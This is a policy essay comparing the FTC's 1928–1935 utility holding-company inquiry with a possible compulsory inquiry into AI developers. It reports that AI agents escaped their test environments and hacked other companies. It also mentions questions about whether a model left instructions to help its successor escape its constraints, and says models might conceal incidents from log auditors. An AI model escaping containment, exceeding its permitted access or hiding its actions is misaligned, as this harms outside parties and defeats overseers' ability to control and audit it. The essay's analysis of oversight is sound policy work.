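# The Federal Trade Commission's 1928–1935 electric utility inquiry as a precedent for gathering evidence before AI rules

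## The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into electric and gas companies, 1928 to 1935

From March 1928 to December 1935, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair methods of competition, investigated the companies that supplied Americans with electricity and gas. The Senate ordered the investigation in Resolution 83. Commission accountants examined corporate books, Commission lawyers put the results on the record at public hearings, and the government printed the testimony, exhibits and reports in more than ninety volumes as Senate Document 92 of the 70th Congress. Congress cited that record when it passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The inquiry is relevant to artificial intelligence because lawmakers again face companies that know far more about their own business than any regulator does. One option is to compel these companies to disclose the facts before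 writing the rules.

### Operating companies, holding companies and pyramiding

An operating company generates or distributes electricity or gas, and by the 1920s it was usually overseen by a state regulator. *From Insull to Enron*, a 2005 legal history by Cudahy and Henderson, traces the industry's growth to a cycle that began with Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York in 1882. Larger plants produced each kilowatt-hour at a lower cost, cheaper power brought new uses and new customers, and the new demand called for even larger plants. This growth took a great deal of capital. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary and from 1892 the president of Chicago Edison, turned to the holding company to expand, and so did his rivals.

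A holding company owns controlling shares in other companies and produces nothing itself. Defenders argued that holding companies gave small local utilities benefits they could not get alone, such as expert management, bulk purchasing and easier access to investors. Owners could also stack holding companies so that a small investment at the top controlled large assets at the bottom, a practice called pyramiding.

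Suppose an operating company has assets of $100 million, and every company in the stack raises half its money from voting shares and half from securities without votes, such as bonds and most preferred stock. If half the voting shares are enough for control, a first holding company needs $25 million of the operating company's voting shares. It raises that $25 million in the same way, so a second holding company can control it in turn.

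| Company | Assets | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| First holding company | $25 million | $12.5 million | $6.25 million |
| Second holding company | $6.25 million | $3.125 million | $1.5625 million |

Whoever invests about $1.56 million in the second holding company therefore controls $100 million of operating assets, a ratio of 1 to 64. Each extra tier divides the required investment by four, so adding a third holding company would reduce it to less than $400,000. In practice, promoters could often control a company with less than half the votes, because thousands of small shareholders rarely acted together.

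Pyramiding also magnified gains and losses. Suppose the non-voting securities pay 5 percent, and each company passes all its profit upward. If the operating company earns 7 percent on its assets, its voting shares earn 9 percent, those of the first holding company 13 percent, and those of the second 21 percent. If the operating company's earnings fall to 4 percent, its voting shares earn 3 percent and the first holding company's earn 1 percent. The second holding company then receives $62,500 but owes $156,250 on its own bonds and preferred stock, so it cannot pay, even though the operating company is still profitable. It then has a strong motive to draw more cash out of its subsidiaries, through dividends or through service fees, which a holding company or its affiliate charges for management, engineering or finance.

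Insull's companies showed how such a structure could harm investors. Cudahy and Henderson call his group dangerously over-leveraged and say its collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. Middle West Utilities, one of its main holding companies, went into receivership in April 1932. The Senate had ordered the Commission's inquiry four years earlier, during a boom, before the stock market crash or any failure on that scale.

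### Why the states could not reach the holding companies

State regulation of electricity spread quickly after 1907, when Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over utility rates. As early as 1898, Insull had urged his fellow executives to accept state control of their prices in return for protected territories.

The bargain assumed that the company before the state commission made its own decisions, but a company owned by a holding company often did not. State law regulated businesses that served the public, and a holding company served no customers. In its annual report for the year to June 1935, the Federal Trade Commission (1935) described the holding company as usually subject to "no regulation or control whatever". It found that many operating companies had signed contracts that handed the real work of running the utility to the parent or a firm the parent chose, leaving only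 "a hollow corporate shell" within the state's jurisdiction. The report traced the whole problem to statutes that had set aside an old common-law rule against one corporation owning stock in another.

Ownership across state lines made state regulation even harder. The Federal Trade Commission's list of companies under examination places the Western Colorado Power Company under Utah Power & Light, which was under the Electric Power & Light Corporation, in the group of Electric Bond & Share, a New York holding company. In Louisville, the Kentucky utility was under a Delaware corporation of the same name, within the Standard Gas & Electric group. A state commission could ask its local company why it paid a particular service fee, but the books that held the true cost of the service belonged to another company, frequently in another state. The fee went into the operating expenses that customers'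 rates had to cover.

A separate gap in regulation opened in January 1927, when the Supreme Court decided *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company*. A Rhode Island company had agreed to sell power for twenty years to a utility in Attleboro, Massachusetts, and delivered it at the state line. The price proved too low, and the Rhode Island commission ordered an increase. The Court struck down the order as a direct burden on interstate commerce. Massachusetts could not set the price either, so only Congress could regulate such sales. Congress had given no agency general authority to do so.

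*Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (1930), an article in the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, gave three estimates of the share of American electricity that crossed state lines: 9.06 percent in 1926, from a Harvard survey; 10.9 percent in 1928, from the industry's trade association; and about 15 percent in 1929, from the Federal Trade Commission. Because the sources differ, some of the apparent growth may reflect differences in method. No state could set the wholesale price of this power at the border, but a state could still set the price at which a local company resold it to households, so the magazine's description of the power as unregulated is a little too strong.

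The *Attleboro* gap and the holding companies' finances were separate problems. A federal rule on interstate wholesale prices would have closed the gap without changing the companies' finances, and the Senate's questions in 1928 were mostly about those finances.

### From the first inquiry to Senate Resolution 83

The Commission had already examined the industry once. In Senate Resolution 329 of February 1925, the Senate asked it to report on the control of electric power companies, with particular attention to General Electric, the equipment manufacturer that had built up Electric Bond & Share. The Commission's first report, *Electric power industry. Control of power companies* (1927), covered the organization, control and ownership of the commercial companies in 310 pages. It reached the Senate in late February 1927, seven weeks after *Attleboro*. A final report followed in January 1928,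 and libraries catalog the two volumes together as *Electric-power industry* (1927).

Senator Thomas Walsh, a Democrat from Montana, wanted an investigation that went further into the holding companies' securities and service fees, and into the industry's political activity. His allies included Senator George Norris of Nebraska and Gifford Pinchot, the former governor of Pennsylvania, both of whom favored public ownership of power. The companies could fairly say that the sponsors had taken sides in a long fight between private and city-owned utilities. Walsh's first attempt failed. He introduced the resolution again on December 17, 1927, asking for the Senate itself to investigate.

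The companies at first opposed any investigation, then worked through friendly senators to have the matter sent to the Federal Trade Commission. They probably wanted to avoid being questioned by Walsh, whose Teapot Dome hearings of 1923 and 1924 had exposed the corrupt leasing of naval oil reserves. A better argument for using the Commission was that it employed economists and accountants and had just spent three years on the same industry. The Senate accepted the change and passed Resolution 83 on February 15, 1928, requiring that the hearings be public.

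Progressive senators disliked the substitution. According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2014 history of the hearings, several of them doubted the agency's ability to review abuses in finance and securities. They also had political objections to its chairman, William Humphrey (Federal Trade Commission, 1928), a former Republican congressman whom President Coolidge had appointed in 1925. Progressives regarded him as a friend of the businesses he was supposed to police.

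According to the Federal Trade Commission's history, the agency's work did much to remove these doubts. This is the agency's judgment of itself, but a contemporary report lends it some support. Time's *Power Probe*, written three years into the inquiry, named Norris, Smith Brookhart of Iowa, Gerald Nye, Robert Howell and Robert La Follette as senators who were eagerly awaiting the Commission's financial disclosures and meant to use them to argue for stricter federal regulation. Whatever these senators had thought of the choice in 1928, they now planned to rely on the Commission's findings.

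Resolution 83 set the Commission a wide task. It was to report every month on:

- the growth of the companies' assets and liabilities, and how they issued securities;
- the relations between holding companies and the companies beneath them, including service contracts and what they cost;
- the value or detriment of holding companies to the public, and any legislation that might correct abuses;
- the industry's spending and other efforts to influence opinion about public ownership of power, and, since 1923, to influence elections.

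The election clause, as the Federal Trade Commission (1936) reprinted it, covered only contests for President, Vice President and the Senate. It left out the House of Representatives and every state and city office.

### Propaganda first, then finance

Hearings opened on March 8, 1928. Commissioner Edgar McCulloch, a former chief justice of Arkansas, presided himself, which was unusual. Robert Healy, the Commission's chief counsel, led the investigation. The Commission's lawyers handled the hearings and the propaganda phase, while its economic division studied the companies' financial structure and management.

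The inquiry's first phase, on publicity, dealt mainly with the National Electric Light Association, the private companies' trade body, and its campaign in newspapers, schools and colleges against city-owned power plants. The second monthly installment, the Federal Trade Commission's *Public utilities. Utility corporations* (1928), went to the Senate on April 16, 1928 and had 185 pages, while the one filed two months later had 637.

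The inquiry received uneven attention outside the hearing room. On May 18, 1928, President Coolidge said he had "very little information" about it (Coolidge Foundation, 2020). Norris complained the same month that newspapers were neglecting it. Press coverage later increased. According to the Federal Trade Commission's history, the *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines in a single month on the ties between utilities and newspapers.

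The finance phase was slower, since accountants had to finish examining a company's books before anyone could testify about them. *Time* reported that the hearings on the North American Company followed a year of work out of public view and opened amid charts and maps in a "schoolroom atmosphere". The first examiner to testify was Smith Brookhart Jr., aged 25, a Commission economist and the son of the Iowa senator. He described a group of 76 companies, most of them controlled by North American, that served 687 communities and produced about 7 percent of the electricity used in the country. Other witnesses spoke fairly well of the group's management. *Time* dated the second phase from these hearings, but the printed record has financial material on individual companies well before that point, with American Gas & Electric in parts 21 and 22 and North American only in parts 33 and 34.

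The inquiry outlasted most of the people who had shaped it. McCulloch died in January 1933 and Walsh in March, just before he was to become Attorney General. Healy left in 1934 to become one of the first members of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Federal Trade Commission also took on other work. From May 1933 it administered the new Securities Act, which occupied 115 people by the time the work passed to the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 1934. The Federal Trade Commission had 535 people in all at the end of June 1935. An urgent study of the textile industry later held up the accountants' field work on utilities for about three months.

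In 1934 Congress extended the inquiry to give a fuller picture of natural gas. Senate Joint Resolution 115 required the Commission to continue until it had investigated the companies it judged needed investigation, and to deliver a final report by the first Monday of January 1936. Since June 1933 an appropriations act had barred the Commission from opening a new investigation at the request of one chamber, so a Senate resolution alone, which Walsh had used in 1928, could no longer start such an inquiry.

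The Commission sent the Senate its recommendations on electric holding companies in January 1935. Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on August 26 of that year, while examiners were still working on gas companies. Between July and December, the examiners entered into the record reports on well over a hundred companies and subjects, most of them connected with natural gas. The inquiry closed on December 31, 1935, when the final report on natural gas went to Congress.

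By the end of the inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission had examined 29 holding companies, 70 subholding companies (holding companies that themselves belonged to a larger one) and 278 operating companies, with combined assets of about $19 billion. That total counts some of the same plant two or three times, because a holding company's main assets are its shares in the companies below it. The operating companies alone had assets of about $7.2 billion.

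### The size of the record

Several figures for the record are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 48,000 typewritten pages and 6,400 exhibits | Testimony and exhibits introduced at public hearings by September 12, 1935 | Federal Trade Commission, annual report for 1935 |
| 79 volumes | Volumes in print on the same date, four of them the Commission's own report | Federal Trade Commission, annual report for 1935 |
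| 94 volumes | The complete numbered series, including one volume still in press | Federal Trade Commission, annual report for 1936 |
| About 52,000 printed pages | The 64 volumes on finance and economics | Federal Trade Commission, annual report for 1936 |
| 96 volumes | "Volumes of reports", without a list | Federal Trade Commission, history of 2014 |
| 63,000 pages | Not established | Popular accounts |

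The count of 94 is the best documented, because the Federal Trade Commission broke it down: 84 volumes of testimony and exhibits, four summary reports, a final report, a combined report and index on publicity, two volumes of appendixes and two of indexes. Parts 1 to 20 hold most of the material on the trade associations' propaganda. The remaining parts, 21 to 84, are the 64 financial volumes.

The two large page counts measure different things, so they cannot be compared or added, and the difference between them does not show growth. One counts typewritten sheets of testimony from all the hearings up to a date in September 1935. The other counts printed pages on one side of the inquiry, including the accountants' and engineers' reports that the Commission printed as exhibits.

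The volume counts are complicated by the separate exhibit books that accompanied the propaganda volumes. One of these, the Federal Trade Commission's *Investigation of utility companies, report pt. 4* (1928), runs to 695 pages and contains exhibits 1435 to 2575. Someone counting the physical books could easily arrive at a number other than 94. It is unknown whether that explains the figure of 96, and the Commission's history has no list to check it against.

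The source of the 63,000-page figure is less clear. It usually appears as a count of pages of "testimony", with a general reference to the Commission's annual reports. The utility chapters of the 1935 and 1936 reports do not contain it, and the 1935 report's count of testimony, three months before the hearings ended, was 15,000 pages lower. The figure may be a later estimate of the whole printed series, but no document establishes that. It is safer to cite 94 volumes and to give the 52,000 pages as the length of the financial part alone.

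Probably few people read the whole record. The Federal Trade Commission had to build a subject index in three sections, and it described the section for parts 46 to 70 as covering about 22,000 pages under some 800 subjects, with around 200,000 references. Most readers, in Congress and elsewhere, probably relied on the summary reports.

### Compute, training data and incidents

A similar inquiry into AI would seek facts about compute, training data and incidents rather than asset values and service fees. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity, the run takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training data is the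 material from which a model learns, including text, images, computer code, people's ratings of a model's answers and, increasingly, the output of other models. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its permitted bounds. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) and the firms that rent them computing capacity hold most of the primary records, such as hardware logs, inventories of datasets and internal incident reports.

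## The case for a compulsory inquiry before AI rules

The argument for investigating first is that developers hold facts that outsiders cannot see, that lawmakers who lack those facts will set the wrong limits, and that sworn, published evidence is useful even before a law exists. Different people hold different parts of this argument. No prominent advocate of AI regulation appears to cite the 1928 inquiry as a model, and none of the people named below is known to have endorsed the analogy with the utilities.

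The closest recent comparison is TIME's *How Public Opinion May Decide the FTC Amazon Antitrust Suit* (2023), which set the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon beside an antitrust investigation that electricity monopolies survived in the 1920s. For AI, Baird (2026), a former counselor to the US commerce secretary, asks Congress in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* to create a commission that would first report within six months, so that a new Congress could legislate in the spring. Baird's precedents are the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

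### What outsiders cannot see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the information gap in detail. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most capable models. It concludes that frontier developers have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on their public disclosures. The average scores were 32 percent for the sources of training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models after release.

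Bommasani and colleagues draw their historical cases from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed uncertainty, and the documents came out only through litigation, decades into a public health crisis. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases still support compulsion, because in both industries the companies had the relevant facts long before the public did.

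However, an inquiry can obtain only what a company knows. Bommasani and colleagues say that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, which is why they also want outsiders to test it. An accountant in 1930 could find out from a holding company's records what it had spent on a service, but an AI developer has no record of the probability that a future model will escape human control. The argument from hidden facts is therefore stronger for compute, testing practices and past incidents than for risks that have not yet materialized.

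### Thresholds written without the facts

A threshold determines which companies or models a rule covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and SB 1047 relied on a training cost of $100 million. The 100-day run in the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the AI Act's threshold but fall well below the executive order's.

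Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect proxies because they depend on what officials can measure, which may not track the risk. Two technical changes make the problem worse. Developers now improve a model's answers partly by using more compute when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance has also fallen. If it halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well below the American threshold.

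An inquiry could test a proposed compute threshold before it became law. If officials had a sworn list of large training runs, with their costs and the incidents later traced to each model, they could check whether models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP cause more incidents than models just below that threshold. If the relationship were weak, another measure, such as the number of users, might work better.

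Bommasani and colleagues reach the milder conclusion that lawmakers should set thresholds and make sure someone can update or replace them. A wrong first threshold does limited damage if it can be revised quickly. The case for investigating first is more persuasive when the threshold would go into a statute that Congress rarely amends.

### From thin evidence to reporting duties

Researchers writing on evidence-based AI policy in 2025 accept that the evidence is thin. They take much of their framing from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review described an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules might prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. It found established evidence of harm from scams, privacy violations and biased outputs, and growing but incomplete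 evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy on these less certain risks need not wait, since some of the evidence is missing because companies do not publish it, and governments can change that. They favor public disclosure of safety practices and test results, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a government system for reporting adverse events, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also define evidence broadly, to include simulations and historical comparisons, and point out that people can predict the harm a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

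Most of these measures are continuing legal duties to report specified facts. The scholars propose no single inquiry, and they warn that the opportunity to set rules may not last. Their work therefore supports the premise of an inquiry better than it supports delaying rules until one is finished. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the report as a framework for policymakers in the state and across the country, and California enacted a disclosure law for frontier developers later that year.

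An inquiry can nevertheless examine training runs and incidents from before a reporting duty takes effect, which the duty itself usually would not cover. It can also show which facts are worth requiring permanently, and which ones companies already collect for their own use and could report at little extra cost.

### Sworn and published evidence

One administration can undo the rules of another. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, including its compute threshold. A printed record is harder to undo. The utility inquiry began under Coolidge, continued under Hoover and ended under Roosevelt. A Democratic Congress drew on evidence that a Republican Senate had ordered the commission to collect.

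An inquiry's record could also help rules survive in court. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a new agency that could investigate, require periodic reports from AI companies and issue rules that courts could review. When a company challenges a federal rule, the agency generally has to show that the facts it gathered support its decision. Documents and testimony from an inquiry would make that easier, but they could not save a rule that exceeded the agency's legal powers.

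Companies can also challenge disclosure rules by arguing that the government is compelling them to speak. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", provided the duty is not too burdensome. An inquiry could establish in advance that a proposed duty meets both conditions. This claim is an inference from the utility precedent and American administrative law, and neither Sunstein nor the California scholars make it.

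Publication may change what companies do before any law passes. Bommasani and colleagues expect that when developers disclose their safety practices and outsiders verify them, lapses will become visible and companies will have a reason to compete on safety. An oath adds to this pressure because an executive who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, which is not a risk with a company's voluntary safety report.

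The evidence that publicity alone is enough is weak. According to TIME, the electricity monopolies of the 1920s survived investigation because they had won over the public. Full publication could also do harm, since a detailed account of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing general information about risks but giving details of specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can fix them.

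### Compelling evidence and waiting for it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 House Democrats had signed letters pressing the two developers to explain. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings. Casar wanted chief executives to testify "under oath" about what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat.

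The letters to the companies contained 23 numbered questions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. Because the signatories were in the minority, they could not subpoena anyone, so the 24 August deadline had no legal force.

Democrats gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations lawmakers have said they will pursue, including ones into AI companies, chips and data centers. Few of these lawmakers seem likely to delay legislation while they investigate. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans to introduce many bills in January 2027.

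The Federal Trade Commission has already compelled companies to provide information about AI. In January 2024 its chair, Lina Khan, presented an inquiry into five companies' AI investments and their partnerships with cloud providers, as Andrews describes in *With AI, FTC vows not to repeat privacy mistakes*. The agency used 6(b) orders, which require companies to submit special reports even if no violation is suspected. That inquiry was more like the utility investigation than what followed in 2026 was, but it covered corporate deals and not training or incidents.

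On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, and that the agency planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the subject was possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands therefore prepare for possible lawsuits against two companies, and may never produce a public account of the industry that lawmakers could use.

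Baird and Sunstein would both combine investigation with early action. Baird wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, while the commission works out the broader framework. Baird's proposal does not mention subpoenas, and developers would be eligible for seats on the commission. Sunstein's agency would have fact-finding powers and could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

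Others ask for evidence without proposing to compel it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 critique, cites an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in June 2026 to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. Testing would produce new evidence, but funding it would not by itself give officials the right to see a company's records. Johnson spoke of a "light touch" framework, which means limited regulation but sets no condition about evidence.

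By September 2026, technology executives were asking for regulation, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### An illustrative inquiry

The design below is an illustration, and none of the people above has proposed it. It would send questions to six to nine companies, including five or six frontier developers and up to three of their cloud providers. Nine is a convenient maximum because a federal agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office to send identical questions to ten or more recipients.

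An order to preserve documents would come first, since companies delete logs and messages in the ordinary course of business. Officers of each company would then answer questions under oath on three subjects:

- Compute: every training run above a stated size, with its dates, chips, cost and estimated FLOP, and the compute used to run models inside the company.
- Training: where the data came from, what share of it other models generated, which safety tests preceded release, and how much time and access outside testers received.
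- Incidents: every incident since a stated date, near misses included, with the date staff noticed and whom they told.

Examiners could check the developers' answers against the cloud companies' records. If a developer swore to a 100-day run on 10,000 chips, but its supplier had billed it for 20,000 over the same period, the extra chips could have performed another 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as using those chips to serve customers, but examiners would know to ask for it.

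Examiners would also audit the companies' answers about incidents. They would have to sample the raw activity logs, because they could not find omitted incidents by checking only those a company had listed. If 5 percent of the logged test sessions contained an unreported incident, a random sample of 60 sessions would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 1 percent, examiners would need about 300 sessions for the same chance. This assumes that they would recognize an incident in the log, which may be difficult if the model concealed what it was doing.

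| Time from start | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Recipients receive the preservation order and the questions |
| Day 60 | Company officers return sworn answers |
| Day 90 | First interim report, on compute |
| Months 3 to 9 | Examiners audit samples and take testimony |
| Month 6 | Second interim report, on training and incidents |
| Month 12 | Final report and recommendations; the inquiry's authority ends |

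The 90-day and six-month reports match the intervals Sunstein and Baird suggest. A year is short compared with the utility inquiry's nearly eight, but that inquiry's examiners covered 377 companies. Each report could have a public version and a confidential annex for trade secrets and unrepaired vulnerabilities.

### Evidence as a way to delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses how calls for more evidence can be a way to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies funded organizations that asked for further studies, which kept the science looking unsettled. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." An AI developer could likewise welcome an inquiry as a way to avoid regulation, and legislators who dislike regulation could vote for an inquiry instead of a law.

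Advocates of a compulsory inquiry can reply that the tobacco strategy worked because the companies controlled both the evidence and the timetable. A legal demand for documents removes much of companies' control over the evidence, and a fixed end date limits how long anyone can argue for waiting for more facts. The utility inquiry ran for six years before Congress set a date for its final report. Interim reports also let lawmakers act before an inquiry closes, as they did in 1935.

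This reply is convincing against a company that stalls by asking for more research. It is weaker against one that goes to court, because a deadline for the investigators does not bind a judge, and it does not stop Congress from ignoring the report. Congress could address part of the problem in the law that authorizes the inquiry, by making a specified reporting duty take effect automatically if the final report is late or if Congress has not acted within a set period after receiving it.

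## The case for AI rules before a full record exists

People who want AI rules without waiting for an inquiry fall into two groups. One wants lawmakers to limit developers now, because the harm from advanced AI could be very large or irreversible, and because demanding proof first favors the companies that control the evidence. The other accepts that lawmakers may know too little to set good limits, so it wants a binding, ongoing reporting requirement that would keep producing evidence.

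### Limits before proof of harm

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants frontier developers to pause or greatly slow their work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) favor an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they think developers are not on course to align it, or make it pursue the goals people intend. They add that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

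Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview in which he spoke as a private citizen, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He was appealing to the companies, not to Congress, but a law requiring this would limit development before any inquiry could report.

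A limit on AI can make sense even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose it costs the economy $20 billion a year and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe in that year by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $50 billion, so the limit is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving is $10 billion and the limit costs more than it saves. Waiting a year to find out which figure is right would lose an expected $30 billion in the first case and save $10 billion in the second.

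Nobody has measured either figure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes a passage from *AI Snake Oil* in which the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dismiss attempts to estimate the risk from human-level AI because, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This is a good objection to any particular estimate, but it does not show that the risk is zero, and a lawmaker who declines to estimate it still has to decide whether to set a limit.

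Advocates of early limits also point out that Congress can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot undo a loss of control over AI. A pause also does permanent harm, such as deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented, so the difference in reversibility is smaller than it looks.

### The critique of evidence-based AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable but object to a standard of proof so high that it blocks even rules that would produce more evidence. One article they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which seventeen researchers asked in 2024 for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later co-wrote the California report.

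The argument for early rules starts with how the existing evidence was produced. Companies publish selectively. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that the assistant sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a model not to insult a demographic group, but it may still associate that group with worse words, which is harder to detect. Many tests meant to assess whether a model is harmless turned out to track its general ability instead.

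A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before its tenth killed the crew in 1986. The earlier successes had made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

Much of the research comes from the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta ranked among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that it did not list. The article later carried a note that several affiliations were missing.

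Casper and colleagues then turn to history and find the tobacco companies' tactics repeated in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess which one concerns AI. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The AI quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed California's AI safety bill.

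The resemblance is striking but proves little. An honest skeptic and a paid one can use the same words, and the danger turned out to be real in all four historical disputes, whereas a fair sample would include false alarms. The ozone and climate cases are more useful because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and people looked for it because of those predictions. If everyone had ignored the predictions until the damage was visible, the evidence would have come later.

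Casper and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than their history might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not necessarily a decisive one, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation. Someone who wants a pause can use their account of biased evidence, but what they recommend is documentation and reporting.

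### Reporting duties that collect evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals that a government could pursue without first deciding which risks are real. The government could require developers to register frontier models, including unreleased ones, assess their risks, have outsiders assess them too, record how much compute they use and where, and report substantial incidents promptly. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully met one goal, by setting up a government AI institute. The European Union had fully met nine and partly met five more.

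A reporting duty can create evidence that an inquiry would never find. Examiners depend on documents that already exist, and lawyers warn companies against recording dangers in emails because an opponent can use them in court. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision about the Ford Pinto, where a company's internal messages about risk counted against it. A developer that has taken this advice may have little for examiners to discover, but a duty to assess each model requires someone to write the assessment down. The duty also produces figures that officials can compare from year to year, and it covers companies founded after an inquiry has closed.

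The European Union already combines binding rules with evidence gathering. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models and to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

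Developers may object that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. They also consider the harm from a badly drawn reporting threshold practically negligible, since at worst some companies would file unnecessary paperwork. They overlook that a threshold set too high, or based on the wrong measure, would leave dangerous models unreported while officials believed they had complete information.

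Reporting duties are also less flexible than an inquiry. Their drafters must decide in advance what to ask, so a company can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a problem nobody foresaw. In an inquiry, an examiner who finds something odd in one document can request others.

### Tenfold growth in twelve months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If a one-year inquiry began when models could do 27-hour tasks, newer models could do 270-hour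 tasks, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time it ended.

In a January analysis, METR (2026) gave a slower rate, a doubling about every seven months, for the period from 2019 to 2025. The choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Time from the start of an inquiry | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
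| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 7 years | 10.6 million times | 4,096 times |

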